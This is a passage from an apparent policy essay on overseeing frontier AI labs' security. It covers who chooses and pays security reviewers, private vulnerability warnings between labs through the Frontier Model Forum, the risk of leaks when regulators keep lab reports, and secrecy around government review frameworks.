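The usual reply is that companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. That system works tolerably well, but it relies on licensing, lawsuits and regulators who inspect the auditors, and it still failed badly at Enron. Security reviewers of AI labs face few of those constraints. The Code says an independent reviewer must not depend financially on the company. A large security firm with hundreds of clients could easily meet that test, but it's harder for a small specialist group with only five or six possible clients.

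It would be better if a regulator chose the reviewer and billed the lab. Labs could also announce each review before it starts, as medical researchers register clinical trials, so that they couldn't hide an unfavourable one. According to the European Commission, members of its Scientific Panel must be independent of every AI provider, and their expertise includes providers' cybersecurity. They could help the AI Office judge a security report, though a part-time panel can't replace a team that spends weeks examining a cluster.

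American states may yet require outside checks. In May 2026, an Illinois bill that would require third-party safety audits was awaiting the governor's signature, according to CIO Dive.

### Warnings between rival labs

Labs can share some details with each other that they wouldn't publish. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit supported by its members Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's director told Congress in June 2026 that all six have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities that are specific to the most advanced models (Meserole, 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*).

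A private message is the best way to warn other labs about a flaw they may have too. Publishing the warning would alert thieves the same day, whereas a private message gives the other labs time to make repairs. The message can be fairly short, since it only needs to describe the flaw, the signs of an attack and the fix. The lab doesn't have to reveal its network design to a competitor that may be trying to hire its engineers.

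There is little public evidence of how well the agreement works. It was in place before the Hugging Face incident, yet Anthropic began searching its records for similar cases after OpenAI's public announcement. Either Anthropic had received no private warning, or it had received one and hadn't searched in response. The agreement may not be to blame, since OpenAI's leaders didn't grasp the significance of the signs in May and June, and a lab can't pass on a warning it has missed. The forum also doesn't include xAI or any Chinese developer.

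Legal uncertainty slows this kind of sharing. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law. He also wanted to know when information that a company voluntarily gives the government might become public. Until that is clear, a cautious lawyer will advise the lab to send the government as little as possible.

### More copies to steal

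Every recipient is another place the details can leak from. The AI Office could end up with current descriptions of the defences at all the leading labs that signed the Code. A spy might find it easier to get into one office in Brussels than into ten labs, especially if December's reports about the CIA and FBI networks are right.

The danger depends on what the reports contain. Regulators can leave the most dangerous details, such as a list of unmonitored machines, at the lab and send an inspector to read them there. In California, the unredacted information already stays with the company. If state officials also had a routine right to read it there, they could check it without creating a second copy.

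Secrecy is harder to justify when it covers the government's own rules. In August, Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the US Commerce Department for the full text of the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models before release. An official had said the framework was finished by 1 August. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

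Officials may have good reasons to hide the test questions, since a lab could train a model to pass them. Those reasons don't justify hiding who receives a lab's confidential information, how they protect it, or what happens when a model fails. A lab needs to know these things before it can safely hand over its details, and the public needs to know them before relying on the government's approval at all.

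### A verdict the public can't check

Restricted review still leaves most people relying on someone else's word. That is somewhat better than having only the lab's word, but how much better depends on facts about the review that labs often leave out. December's unpublished ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, came without those facts.

A lab could publish the reviewers' names, who chose and paid them, which systems they could enter, what they were not allowed to examine, whether they agreed with the redactions, and how many serious problems remained unfixed when they left. A thief would gain very little from this. With these details, readers would know that the reviewers' approval didn't cover the research cluster if the reviewers had never entered it.
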